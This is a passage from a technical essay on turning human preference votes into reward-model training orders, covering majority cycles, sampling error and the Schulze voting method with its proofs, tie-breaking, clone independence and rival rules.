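In their example, three responses form a circle, each preferred to the next by two thirds of annotators. The log-odds of each majority are log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, around the circle, but differences in reward around the circle must sum to 0. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best available rewards are all equal, which predicts a 50 per cent split for every pair. If both responses in each pair are drawn uniformly and independently from the three, the agreement cost is about 0.038.

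Now suppose the embedding does not distinguish the first response from the third. Against the second response, the first gets two thirds of the votes and the third gets one third, so their average is one half. Every averaged share is then one half, and the circle disappears. The agreement cost falls to zero and the embedding loss rises to 0.038, leaving the total unchanged. The conflict no longer appears in the coarser reward model, but the model predicts the annotators' choices no better.

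Dong, Yu and Poupart also show that frequent cycles with clear majorities imply a minimum agreement cost. Their lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles never falls as the embedding becomes finer, though they do not prove that the frequency itself always rises. They also find that policy training can raise or lower the frequency, because it changes which responses the policy writes.

They conclude that an embedding can be too rich as well as too poor. However, if a finer embedding preserves every distinction of a coarser one, a reward model using it can always reproduce the coarser one's rewards by assigning equal rewards to the responses that the coarser one merged. With unlimited data and no restriction on how the reward depends on the embedding, the lowest achievable loss therefore cannot rise as the embedding gets finer. Any rise in the total must come from a restriction on the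 rewards, such as the one their lower bound assumes, or from imperfect fitting or estimation.

The paper's experiments use joke ratings (Jester), rankings of types of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). On all three datasets, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the embedding gains dimensions, and their total is often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no cycle rate for any dataset. A rising agreement cost does not imply a cycle, since three shares of 60 per cent in a consistent order also produce a rising cost.

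### Leaderboards and feedback datasets

Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, offers a much larger set of votes. The candidates are whole models, and the site's leaderboard gives each a single Bradley–Terry score. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested those scores on 1.8 million votes covering 129 models and found that they understate how often the better of two related models wins. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

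Both figures put the same model ahead, so the fitted odds are off but there is no cycle. Bakshi and colleagues also report that statistical models designed to capture circular win rates predicted new votes hardly any better than plain scores did, and that their correction for related models barely changed the leaderboard's order. These results are good evidence that cycles among whole models are rare or weak, but weaker evidence about individual responses, because Arena averages over prompts and cycles on different prompts can cancel out.

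Cycles do appear in smaller samples from the same site. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle among gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm in a dataset of 33,000 conversations involving 20 models. If the conversations were spread evenly across pairs of models, each pair would have about 174 votes, including ties. The standard error of a vote share would then be almost 4 percentage points, so chance could create a cycle among models of similar quality.

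Other published results describe inconsistency within a single judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, tests AI judges on sets of three answers. GPT-4o's choices were circular in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 per cent. Among human annotators, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds that inconsistency between similar prompts is typical in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Neither result measures majority cycles. These can arise even when every annotator is consistent, and inconsistent annotators can still produce majorities without cycles if their errors cancel.

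Developers may also remove cycles before anyone counts them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for preparing preference data, lists near ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups of annotators as common sources of circular preferences. If a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the method corrects the offending comparisons or gives them less weight. This is sensible for near ties and mistakes, but when groups of annotators want different things, it settles the conflict in favour of whichever response the trusted reward model scores higher.

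### Circles that come from small panels

Measuring true majority cycles would require many people to judge every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. Community Alignment comes closer to this than most datasets, but each annotator picks the best of four responses, which gives a preference for only three of the six pairs. A prompt with ten annotators therefore has an average of five judgments per pair, and the majority in a sample that small often differs from the majority in the population.

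Suppose 55 per cent of a large population prefer A to B. In a random panel of 15 people, the majority prefers B about 35 per cent of the time. Now suppose 55 per cent of the population also prefer B to C, and 55 per cent prefer A to C, so the population's order is A > B > C. A separate panel judges each pair. If each panel agrees with the population's majority with probability s, the three results form a circle that is absent from the population's preferences with probability s²(1 − s) + s(1 − s)² = s(1 − s).

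| People on each panel | Chance that a panel's majority is wrong | Chance of a false circle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 24% |
| 15 | 35% | 23% |
| 101 | 16% | 13% |
| 401 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

So if researchers found circles in 20 per cent of such triples with panels of 15, that would not be evidence of even one circle in the population's preferences. Fewer circles arise by chance when the same people rank all three responses, because no individual ranking contains a circle. With 15 people and true ties on every pair, the rate is about 8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for separate panels.

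Strong cycles are easier to detect. If each of three responses in a cycle truly beats the next with two thirds of the votes, separate panels of 15 find all three majorities correctly about 76 per cent of the time. Weak cycles may be impossible to confirm. Manigo's 46-vote lead over Hutchinson in Oakland came from more than 22,000 ballots. That is a real majority in an election, because the ballots are the whole vote. In a random sample of that size, the same lead would be about a third of a standard error, too small to distinguish from a tie.

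Panel majorities will therefore form circles regularly, even on prompts where the wider population has none, so a rule that takes them as input needs some way to order the responses in those cases. If the panels are equally large and sampling error caused the circle, it makes sense to doubt the narrowest majority first, because small panels get close contests wrong far more often than lopsided ones.

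## How the Schulze method turns a cycle into an order

In 1997 Markus Schulze proposed a voting rule that determines which majorities to disregard, even when one majority belongs to several cycles. Members of a mailing list about election methods discussed it over the next year.

Schulze keeps a list of the method's users in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). By October 2026, it covered more than 200 organisations with over 4 million members in total. Debian, the volunteer project behind a popular version of Linux, adopted the method in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and the Wikimedia Foundation used it for three elections to its board of trustees. Most of the other users are clubs, student unions, small parties and software projects, though the Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums. The list also includes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a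 divided group might agree on.

### The strength of a path

In the margin graph, each response is a point, and each majority win is an arrow from the winner to the loser, labeled with the majority margin. A path from X to Y follows arrows from X to Y without visiting any response twice.

The *path strength* is the smallest margin along the path, so a path is only as strong as its weakest link. Write P[X,Y] for the strength of the strongest path from X to Y, or 0 if there is no path. The *Schulze order* places X above Y when

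P[X,Y] > P[Y,X].

If the two strengths are equal, the method leaves X and Y tied.

A path works like an indirect argument. If a majority prefers X to V and another majority prefers V to Y, that is some reason to put X above Y, even if X loses to Y directly. A path is only as strong as its weakest step, and the method compares the strongest path from X to Y with the strongest path from Y to X.

The nine annotators' margins were 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C, and 1 for C over A.

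| Pair | Strongest path forwards | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B, strength 3 | B→C→A, strength 1 | A above B |
| B and C | B→C, strength 5 | C→A→B, strength 1 | B above C |
| A and C | A→B→C, strength 3 | C→A, strength 1 | A above C |

The Schulze method gives the order A > B > C. Every path that runs against this order includes C's 5–4 win over A, the weakest link in the cycle and the only majority the order contradicts. Reward fitting left ties here, both with all the votes and with majority labels.

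If there is a Condorcet winner, no arrow leads to it. Every path strength towards it is then 0, and it comes first.

### Four responses and three circles

Now take 25 annotators and four responses:

- 8 annotators rank D > A > B > C
- 6 annotators rank C > D > B > A
- 4 annotators rank A > B > C > D
- 4 annotators rank C > A > D > B
- 3 annotators rank B > C > A > D

| Comparison | For | Against | Majority margin |
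|---|---|---|---|
| D over B | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| C over D | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| A over B | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| B over C | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| D over A | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| C over A | 13 | 12 | 1 |

These majorities form three cycles: A→B→C→A, B→C→D→B, and A→B→C→D→A. Each response loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set contains all four responses.

The next table gives the strongest path from the response in each row to the response in each column.

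| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 (A→B) | 5 (A→B→C) | 5 (A→B→C→D) |
| B | 3 (B→C→D→A) | – | 5 (B→C) | 5 (B→C→D) |
| C | 3 (C→D→A) | 9 (C→D→B) | – | 9 (C→D) |
| D | 3 (D→A) | 11 (D→B) | 5 (D→B→C) | – |

The strongest path can be indirect. C beats A directly by a margin of only 1, but the path through D has links of 9 and 3, so its strength is 3.

A's strongest paths to B, C and D have strengths 7, 5 and 5, and the strongest path back from each has strength 3, so A comes first. The same comparison puts C above both B and D by 9 to 5, and D above B by 11 to 5. The Schulze order is A > C > D > B.

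A comes first even though it loses directly to both C and D and only four of the 25 annotators rank it first. It wins because its defeats are narrow. A's worst loss is by a margin of 3, whereas C loses to B by 5, D loses to C by 9, and B loses to D by 11. Schulze presents the method as a slight modification of the older Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Ordinary reward fitting would give a different result here because C and D have equal Borda scores, slightly above A's.

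As a complete ranking, A > C > D > B is open to criticism because it contradicts three majorities: B over C, D over A, and C over A. On the same margins, a related rule called ranked pairs gives C > D > A > B, which contradicts only the majority for B over C. A reward model learns from every place in the ranking, including those below first, which hardly matter in an election with one winner.

### Deleting the weakest majorities

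A procedure that does not use paths gives the same winner. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet suggested resolving conflicts between majorities by rejecting those with the smallest pluralities until the rest are consistent. Applied literally to the four responses, this rule removes the majorities with margins of 1, 3 and 5. The remaining majorities rank A above B, and C above D above B, but they no longer relate A to C or D.

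Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026) refine the idea in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*. Their procedure also deletes the weakest arrows first, but after each deletion it checks for any response, or group of responses still joined in a cycle, with no remaining arrow coming in from outside. It keeps those and discards the others. They prove that the survivors are exactly the responses that the Schulze method leaves unbeaten.

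In the example, deleting C→A, with its margin of 1, leaves all four responses connected in a cycle. Deleting D→A, with its margin of 3, leaves A with no defeats, so A wins and the procedure stops. Applying the procedure again to B, C and D alone ranks the rest. Their weakest link is B→C, and deleting it leaves C > D > B, the same order as in the path table. This version sets aside the majority for B over C only after ranking A first, so it can rank A against C and D, which Condorcet's literal advice cannot do.

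### Computing the strongest paths

Listing every path by hand becomes hopeless quickly, because the number of paths grows explosively with the number of responses. A standard technique from the 1960s, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, avoids the listing. It starts by setting P[J,K] to the margin of J over K where J beats K, and to 0 otherwise. Then it runs three nested loops, always with I, J and K different:

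```
for each middle response I:
    for each starting response J:
        for each final response K:
            P[J,K] = max( P[J,K], min( P[J,I], P[I,K] ) )
```

The last line checks whether the path from J to K through I is stronger than the strongest one found so far. After the first few responses have served as I, P holds the strongest paths whose intermediate stops are all among those responses. Once every response has served as I, P holds the strongest paths overall.

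On the four responses, the algorithm makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 checks:

- With A in the middle, C gains a path to B of strength 1.
- With B in the middle, A and D each gain a path to C of strength 5.
- With C in the middle, A and B each gain a path to D of strength 5, and B gains a path to A of strength 1.
- With D in the middle, the paths from B and C to A rise from 1 to 3, and the path from C to B rises from 1 to 9.

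Schulze warns programmers that the outermost loop must run over the middle response. If the innermost loop did so instead, a single pass would leave B's path to A at 1, because the program would check the route through D before finding any path from B to D.

For m responses, the loops take time proportional to m³, and counting the votes takes time proportional to the number of annotators times m². Both are manageable for ordinary annotation, where collecting enough judgments per pair is far harder. Nine responses need 504 checks, so a dataset of 100,000 prompts with nine responses each needs about 50 million checks, which a computer can do in seconds.

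The cubic cost begins to matter with thousands of responses to one prompt, and several teams have reduced it.

| Method | What it returns | Growth in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Three loops | The whole order | m³ |
| Fast matrix multiplication | The whole order | about m^2.69 |
| Algorithm from 2021 | All unbeaten responses | m² log⁴ m |
| Algorithm from 2024 | One unbeaten response | m² log m |

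The 2021 algorithm comes from Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu's *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*. An algorithm that reads the whole table of margins can hardly be faster, since the table has about m² entries. The paper also shows that counting the votes probably takes longer than finding the winners when there are about as many voters as candidates and every voter ranks every candidate. There is much less to count when annotators judge only a few pairs each.

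*Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2024) presents the simpler algorithm. It picks a response at random, computes the strongest paths from it to all the others and back, and keeps only the responses that rank above it. Then it picks again from those. The average number of rounds grows only logarithmically with m. Each round has to search the whole graph, because a path between two remaining responses may run through a discarded one.

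These savings apply to finding winners, but a reward model needs the whole order. The options for computing it are the three loops and fast matrix multiplication, which Sornat and colleagues describe as potentially impractical.

Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2018), in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, tested how the three-loop algorithm scales by using Spotify's daily music charts as ballots, one for each country and day. The algorithm ranked 9,698 songs in 71 minutes and 14,187 songs in 221 minutes, and they stopped it after five hours on 18,407 songs. Their program, which splits the work among many processors, found the winners of the largest set in under six and a half minutes on four machines with eight cores each. They suggest extending it to rank the top songs by repeatedly removing the winner, but this may not reproduce the original Schulze order, because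 removing a song also removes the paths through it.

### Why the order cannot run in a circle

Majorities can form a circle, so it is not obvious that comparisons between paths cannot. The proof depends on one inequality. For any three responses,

P[X,Z] ≥ min(P[X,Y], P[Y,Z]).

This holds because the strongest path from X to Y, followed by the strongest path from Y to Z, forms a route from X to Z. The route's weakest link is the weaker of the two paths' weakest links. If the route visits some response twice, cutting out the loop between the visits cannot make the weakest remaining link any weaker, so there is a path from X to Z at least as strong as this route.

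Suppose X is above Y and Y is above Z, which means P[X,Y] > P[Y,X] and P[Y,Z] > P[Z,Y]. We need to show that P[X,Z] > P[Z,X]. Schulze splits the proof into two cases.

**Case 1: P[X,Y] is at least as large as P[Y,Z].**

1. The inequality gives P[X,Z] ≥ P[Y,Z], because P[Y,Z] is the smaller of the two strengths.
2. Going from Z to Y by way of X gives P[Z,Y] ≥ min(P[Z,X], P[X,Y]).
3. But P[X,Y] ≥ P[Y,Z] > P[Z,Y], so P[X,Y] is too large to be that minimum. The minimum must be P[Z,X], and therefore P[Z,X] ≤ P[Z,Y].
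4. Together, P[Z,X] ≤ P[Z,Y] < P[Y,Z] ≤ P[X,Z].

**Case 2: P[X,Y] is smaller than P[Y,Z].**

1. The inequality gives P[X,Z] ≥ P[X,Y].
2. Going from Y to X by way of Z gives P[Y,X] ≥ min(P[Y,Z], P[Z,X]).
3. But P[Y,Z] > P[X,Y] > P[Y,X], so the minimum must be P[Z,X], and therefore P[Z,X] ≤ P[Y,X].
4. Together, P[Z,X] ≤ P[Y,X] < P[X,Y] ≤ P[X,Z].

In both cases X is above Z, so the relation is transitive and has no cycles of any length. For example, if X were above Y, Y above Z, Z above W and W above X, transitivity would put X above W. But W is already above X, and two responses cannot each be above the other.

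The proof uses only the annotators' pairwise margins, so it still holds if each annotator judged only a few pairs or if some contradicted themselves.

### A tie that no reward can represent

An order without circles may still be unsuitable for a reward model. Consider a different group of nine annotators:

- 4 annotators rank A > B > C
- 2 annotators rank C > A > B
- 2 annotators rank C > B > A
- 1 annotator ranks B > C > A

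A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 4, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The margins are 3, 1 and 1, so two links tie for weakest. P[A,B] is 3, and the other five path strengths are all 1. The method places A above B but leaves C tied with both.

No reward function can represent this relation. If equal rewards stand for ties, then r(C) = r(A) and r(C) = r(B), so r(A) = r(B), but A has to score higher than B. The relation is a strict partial order, so it has no cycles but may leave pairs unranked, and the unranked pairs need not fall into groups of equals. Csar and colleagues describe the method's output as a weak order, which would require such groups, but the rankings from these nine annotators are a counterexample.

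A reward model can still rank A above B, which is the only strict ranking in the Schulze order. It could use C > A > B, A > C > B or A > B > C, but each of these adds a judgment about C that the Schulze order does not contain.

Equal margins become rarer as the number of annotators grows, so larger panels remove the problem of ties when there are three responses. With four, ties can remain even when all the margins differ. Suppose A beats B by 9 and C by 11, B beats D by 13, C beats D by 15, D beats A by 3, and B beats C by 1. The strongest path from B to C is B→D→A→C, and the strongest path from C to B is C→D→A→B. Both have strength 3 because their weakest link is D→A, so B and C tie even though a majority prefers B.

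When all the margins differ, two responses can tie only by sharing a weakest link in this way. Suppose X and Y tie and the shared link, with margin s, leads into W. The links after W are all stronger than s, so W has paths to both X and Y that are stronger than s. Neither X nor Y can have such a path to W, because joining it to W's path to the other would make a path between X and Y stronger than s. W therefore ranks above both, so distinct margins always produce a single winner and, by the same argument in reverse, a single last place.

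The responses between the top and the bottom may not be completely ordered. Arora and colleagues prove that every strict partial order with one top and one bottom element is the Schulze order of some set of rankings, even if all the margins must differ. With five responses, the middle three can therefore repeat the pattern from the nine-annotator example. Schulze likewise says that the method "usually doesn't find a unique linear order". The example with B and C shows that distinct vote counts do not guarantee a complete ranking, contrary to what Goto and colleagues suggest.

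### Breaking the ties

Arora and colleagues show that breaking ties with the ranking of one randomly chosen annotator can bring the cycle back. In the example with nine annotators, the Schulze order puts A above B and leaves the other two pairs tied. If the chosen annotator ranks B > C > A, that ranking puts B above C and C above A, and the result is A > B > C > A.

Schulze's own procedure uses annotators to break ties between links instead of ties between responses. It puts the annotators in a random order and goes through them one by one. If two links have equal margins and the current annotator agrees with one and disagrees with the other, the first counts as slightly stronger. A random order of the responses breaks any remaining ties.

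For the nine annotators, the links to separate are B→C and C→A:

- An annotator who ranks A > B > C agrees with B→C and disagrees with C→A. This makes C→A the weakest link, and the order becomes A > B > C.
- An annotator who ranks C > A > B or C > B > A agrees with C→A and disagrees with B→C. This makes B→C the weakest link, and the order becomes C > A > B.
- The annotator who ranks B > C > A agrees with both links, so the procedure moves on to the next person.

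Four annotators would give one order and four would give the other, so each order has a probability of one half. The order A > C > B never occurs.

Two responses can still tie after the links are ranked if the strongest paths between them, one in each direction, share the same weakest link. Schulze then forbids that link and looks for the strongest paths without it, repeating this until the tie breaks. In the four-response example, forbidding D→A leaves C with no winning path to B, while B still has its direct win over C. So B goes above C, and the order is A > B > C > D. Different pairs may have different forbidden links, so the earlier proof of transitivity does not cover the completed order, but Schulze proves separately that this order is also transitive.

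Arora and colleagues propose a simpler method, adding a different tiny random amount to each margin before the calculation. This is enough if only the winner matters, but it does not guarantee a complete order, because ties through a shared link can occur even when every margin is different.

With a random step, two developers with identical annotations could train on different orders unless they also use the same random draw. They could instead ask a tenth annotator. If that person ranked A > B > C, the margin of B over C would rise to 2 and C's lead over A would disappear, which gives A > B > C. A ranking of C > A > B would produce C > A > B. But a ranking of B > C > A would make all three margins equal to 2, and all three responses would tie.

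### When annotators skip a pair

So far every annotator has ranked every response. With n annotators, a response that gets v votes against a rival then has a margin of 2v − n, so ranking the majorities by margin or by votes gives the same order. Goto and colleagues prove that the margin and vote versions of the method then have the same winners.

They can differ when annotators skip pairs. Suppose A beats B by 5 to 0, B beats C by 12 to 9, and C beats A by 8 to 4.

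| Comparison | Margin | Votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 5 |
| B over C | 3 | 12 |
| C over A | 4 | 8 |

Measured by margins, the weakest link is B→C and the order is C > A > B. Measured by winning votes, which depend mainly on the number of people on the winning side, the weakest link is A→B and the order is B > C > A. The second measure therefore drops A→B, on which all five people agreed, and keeps B→C, which was split 12–9.

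Schulze leaves the choice between margins and winning votes open and gives an argument for each. With margins, two annotators with opposite rankings always cancel out. With winning votes, candidate B cannot win if more voters rank candidate A first than rank B above at least one other candidate. That protection makes sense in an election, where voters leave off candidates they dislike or know nothing about. But annotators usually skip a pair because nobody showed it to them, so the number of votes for the winner of a pair largely reflects how many comparisons the developer paid for. This is a good reason to prefer margins.

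For the same reason, Schulze's rule for incomplete ballots is unsuitable for annotation. The rule treats a voter as preferring every candidate on the ballot to every candidate left off, so it would count each response that an annotator never saw as a loss to every response that the annotator ranked. A developer should calculate the margins only from pairs that people actually judged.

Even margins can mislead when some pairs have many more judgments than others. A 53–47 split has a margin of 6 and a 3–0 result has a margin of 3, so the method would set the 3–0 result aside first. Yet the 53–47 split is weaker evidence of a real majority. If a population were evenly divided, a particular side would get at least 53 votes in a sample of 100 about 31 per cent of the time, but would get all three votes in a sample of three only 12.5 per cent of the time.

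Schulze's definition works with any consistent way of ranking majorities from strongest to weakest, not only by margin. A developer could therefore divide each margin by the square root of the number of judgments behind it, which gives 0.6 for the 53–47 split and about 1.7 for the 3–0 result. The path calculation and the transitivity proof would stay the same.

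## What the Schulze method guarantees, and how rival rules differ

On the four responses judged by 25 annotators, the Schulze order contradicts three majorities and ranked pairs contradicts only one. One profile isn't enough to choose between two rules, so social choice theorists ask which properties a rule has on every possible profile. The Schulze method has many of these properties but lacks some that matter for reward data.

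### Six properties that hold

Schulze proves more than a dozen properties of the method. Six of them bear directly on a reward model that learns from its order.

| Property | Requirement | Why it matters for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | A response that beats every other by majority comes first | Training should not favour a response over one that most annotators prefer to it and to everything else |
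| Choice from the Smith set | Every member of the Smith set ranks above every response outside it | A cycle among the leading responses should not help a response that loses to all of them |
| Unanimity | If every annotator prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y | Rewarding Y above X would please nobody |
| Monotonicity | Moving X up in some annotators' rankings never lowers X | Extra support should not reduce a reward |
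| Reversal symmetry | Reversing every annotator's ranking reverses the order | Asking which response is worse should lead to the same rewards as asking which is better |
| Independence of clones | Splitting a response into several that everyone ranks side by side leaves the other responses in the same order | The number of paraphrases in the sample should not affect the result |

Most of the proofs take a few lines because they only involve tracking paths. No arrow enters the Smith set from outside, so every path into it has strength 0. If X moves up in someone's ranking, the arrows out of X get stronger and the arrows into X get weaker, which can only strengthen paths from X and weaken paths to X. Reversing all the rankings reverses every arrow, so the strongest path from X to Y becomes the strongest path from Y to X.

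If all n annotators prefer X to Y, the Schulze method ranks X above Y. The link from X to Y has margin n, the largest possible. A path from Y back to X could match that strength only if every link in it were also unanimous. Each annotator's preferences would then form a cycle, which is impossible if their rankings are consistent.

This argument assumes that everyone judged every pair. In the earlier example with skipped pairs, B beat C by 12 to 9 and C beat A by 8 to 4. If only two people had compared A with B, both preferring A, that margin of 2 would be the weakest link in the cycle, and the Schulze order would be B > C > A, with B above A. Dividing each margin by the square root of the number of judgments on that pair fixes this case, because B's win over C becomes the weakest link.

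Schulze also proves that removing a response from outside the Smith set never changes the order inside it. A developer can therefore add poor responses to the comparisons without changing the order at the top. The Borda count lacks this property, as the example of the five annotators showed.

### Where the guarantees stop

Local independence requires that removing the response in first or last place leaves the others in the same order. The Schulze method fails this condition for the four responses, which it ranks A > C > D > B. Without B, C beats both D and A, and D beats A, so the order becomes C > D > A. A falls from first to last because its strongest paths to C and D both ran through B. A developer who discarded the worst response to each prompt and then recalculated the order could therefore train towards a different response.

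Merging two groups of annotators can also overturn a result on which both groups agree. Suppose two teams judge the same three responses:

- The first team has 18 people, with the rankings of the original nine annotators doubled, so the Schulze method puts A first.
- The second team has 11 people. Six rank A > C > B and five rank C > A > B, so A is the Condorcet winner.

In the combined group of 29, C beats both A and B by 15 to 14. C is now the Condorcet winner, although neither team put it first. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites a 1978 theorem by Young and Levenglick that every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners has this defect. Rules that add up points, such as Borda, don't have it. A developer who buys comparisons in batches should therefore recompute the order from the combined margins, because the full data can produce a different winner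 even when the batches agree.

Schulze acknowledges two further failures of his method. Adding annotators can hurt a response that they favour, and no Condorcet-consistent rule avoids this problem entirely. The winner can also change when someone adds a response that every annotator considers worse than an existing one. The method guarantees that an added response won't change the winner only if that response is outside the Smith set, and a response can belong to that set even if every annotator prefers a particular rival.

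### Paraphrases as clones

A language model that answers the same prompt many times tends to repeat a few answers in different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of each answer in a dataset may reflect how responses were sampled and filtered as much as anyone's preferences. Rewards that depend on that number would then depend on arbitrary details of how the dataset was built.

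Elections have a similar problem when two candidates split a vote. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as a set of candidates whom every voter ranks together, with no other candidate in between. B and C were clones for the five annotators in the discussion of Borda, since three ranked A > B > C and two ranked B > C > A. Under Borda, A beats B by 3 to 2 without C, but B comes first when C is included. The Schulze method puts A first in both cases.

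The method resists clones because all members of a clone set have the same margin against any given outsider. Replacing the only clone in a path with another doesn't change the path's strength, and shortening a path that visits several clones so that it visits only one cannot weaken it. Adding clones therefore leaves path strengths between outsiders unchanged, and each clone has the same path strengths to and from outsiders as the response it replaced. This property protects the winner and also the full ranking, which a reward model needs.

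Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, point out that independence of clones determines which set of clones wins but not which member of the set. They study a stricter property, composition consistency, which requires a rule to give the same result as it would by choosing first between the clone sets and then within the winning set. Most of the clone-independent rules they examine fail it, though one variant of ranked pairs passes.

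The four responses show how the basic Schulze method can fail composition consistency. Suppose A has two wordings, A1 and A2, which every annotator ranks next to each other, and 14 of the 25 annotators prefer A1. The margin of A1 over A2 is 3, but the path A2→B→C→D→A1 also has strength 3, so the two wordings tie for first place. A two-stage vote would choose A1. Schulze claims composition consistency for the version with random tie-breaking, and a tie between two wordings of one answer does little harm to a reward model anyway. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that returns a full ranking can satisfy their extended version of the property while treating all annotators alike.

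### Near-duplicates that annotators separate

A bigger limitation is that real paraphrases rarely meet Tideman's definition. Suppose an annotator finds A, B and its paraphrase B′ equally good and ranks them at random. A then falls between B and B′ one third of the time. If even one annotator ranks them this way, the guarantee no longer applies, and with ten such annotators the chance that none does is under 2 per cent.

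The separations can change the winner. Suppose that five of nine annotators prefer A to B, so A wins. The developer then adds B′, and the full rankings are:

- 3 annotators rank A > B > B′
- 3 annotators rank B > B′ > A
- 2 annotators rank B′ > A > B
- 1 annotator ranks B′ > B > A

Seven of the nine annotators rank the paraphrases next to each other. A still beats B by 5 to 4, but B beats B′ by 6 to 3 and B′ beats A by 6 to 3. A's win over B is the weakest link in this new cycle, so the Schulze order is B > B′ > A, and A drops from first to last. If the two annotators in the third group had ranked A > B′ > B instead, A would have remained the Condorcet winner.

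This result is defensible, since most annotators do prefer B′ to A. But the same reversal can occur when the vote shares hardly differ. If A beats B with 50.1 per cent, B′ beats A with 50.2 per cent and B beats B′ with 50.3 per cent, the order is again B > B′ > A. Even a very close paraphrase can flip a contest that is near enough to an even split.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines near-duplicates by their distance in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together, instead of by rankings. A method of learning rewards is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing reward by more than δ. Unlike Tideman's condition, which covers only the result of the vote, this one limits changes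 to the rewards themselves.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting with a penalty on large rewards fails this test, and they propose a weighted loss that passes it:

L(r) = −Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The weight w(y) is the share of the embedding space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. Responses in a crowded region share that region, so each has a smaller weight.

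Their illustration uses a square with responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the duplicate a weight of 0.395 and cuts the original's to 0.025. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The pair's combined weight of 0.42 is slightly more than the original's 0.375, and this excess vanishes as the two points get closer. The proof of robustness also assumes that each annotator's reward changes gradually across the space, so that near-duplicates get similar vote shares.

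The weighted loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, so it is not Condorcet consistent. It also doesn't handle every case covered by Tideman's definition of clones. In the example with five annotators, suppose the embedding puts B and C close together, giving A half the weight and B and C a quarter each. B still gets the highest reward, because it overtakes A once C's weight exceeds a fifth. B and C are clones in Tideman's sense, since everyone ranks them side by side. But everyone also prefers B to C, so their rewards are not close, which violates the assumption behind the weighted loss.

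| | Independence of clones | Robustness to approximate clones |
|---|---|---|
| What makes two responses clones | Every annotator ranks them side by side | They lie close together in an embedding space |
| Can annotators strongly prefer one to the other? | Yes | No |
| Can annotators place another response between them? | No | Yes |
| What stays stable | The order of the other responses | All existing rewards, approximately |
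| Method with the guarantee | Schulze | Weighted Bradley–Terry loss |

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted loss on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but adding near-duplicates moved art into first place. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they say it provides no evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

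The guarantee also depends on the embedding. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must decide which responses count as close. A poor embedding could place two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" near each other, and the weighted loss would then treat them as near-duplicates despite the important difference.

Another option is to group similar responses before counting the votes. Procaccia and colleagues suggest this because a new response often appears in only one comparison, while a group of similar responses appears in many. For any rule that treats all candidates alike, Berker and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that produces a composition-consistent version by voting first on sets of clones and then on their members. The algorithm handles exact clones, but a developer could adapt the idea to similar responses by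 grouping them by their embeddings, applying the Schulze method to the groups, and then ordering the responses within each group. This would reduce the influence of repeated answers, though the result would depend on how the developer grouped the responses.

### Six answers to the same cycles

The Schulze method has several rivals that also rank a Condorcet winner first. They differ in how they handle cycles:

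- Ranked pairs takes the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a circle with those already kept.
- Kemeny's rule chooses the order that contradicts the smallest total margin.
- Copeland's rule counts the rivals that each response beats.
- Minimax, the Simpson–Kramer method under another name, ranks responses by the size of their worst defeat, smallest first.
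- Split Cycle finds the narrowest majority in every cycle and discards it. The remaining majorities count as defeats, and any response without a defeat wins.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020) proposed the last of these in *Split Cycle*. The margins among the four responses were D over B by 11, C over D by 9, A over B by 7, B over C by 5, D over A by 3, and C over A by 1.

| Rule | Result on the four responses | Independent of clones? | Growth in running time |
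|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | A > C > D > B | Yes | m³ |
| Ranked pairs | C > D > A > B | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking | m³ |
| Kemeny | C > D > A > B | No | up to m! |
| Copeland | C and D tie, then A and B tie | No | m² |
| Minimax | A > C > D > B | No | m² |
| Split Cycle | A and C both undefeated | Yes | m³ |

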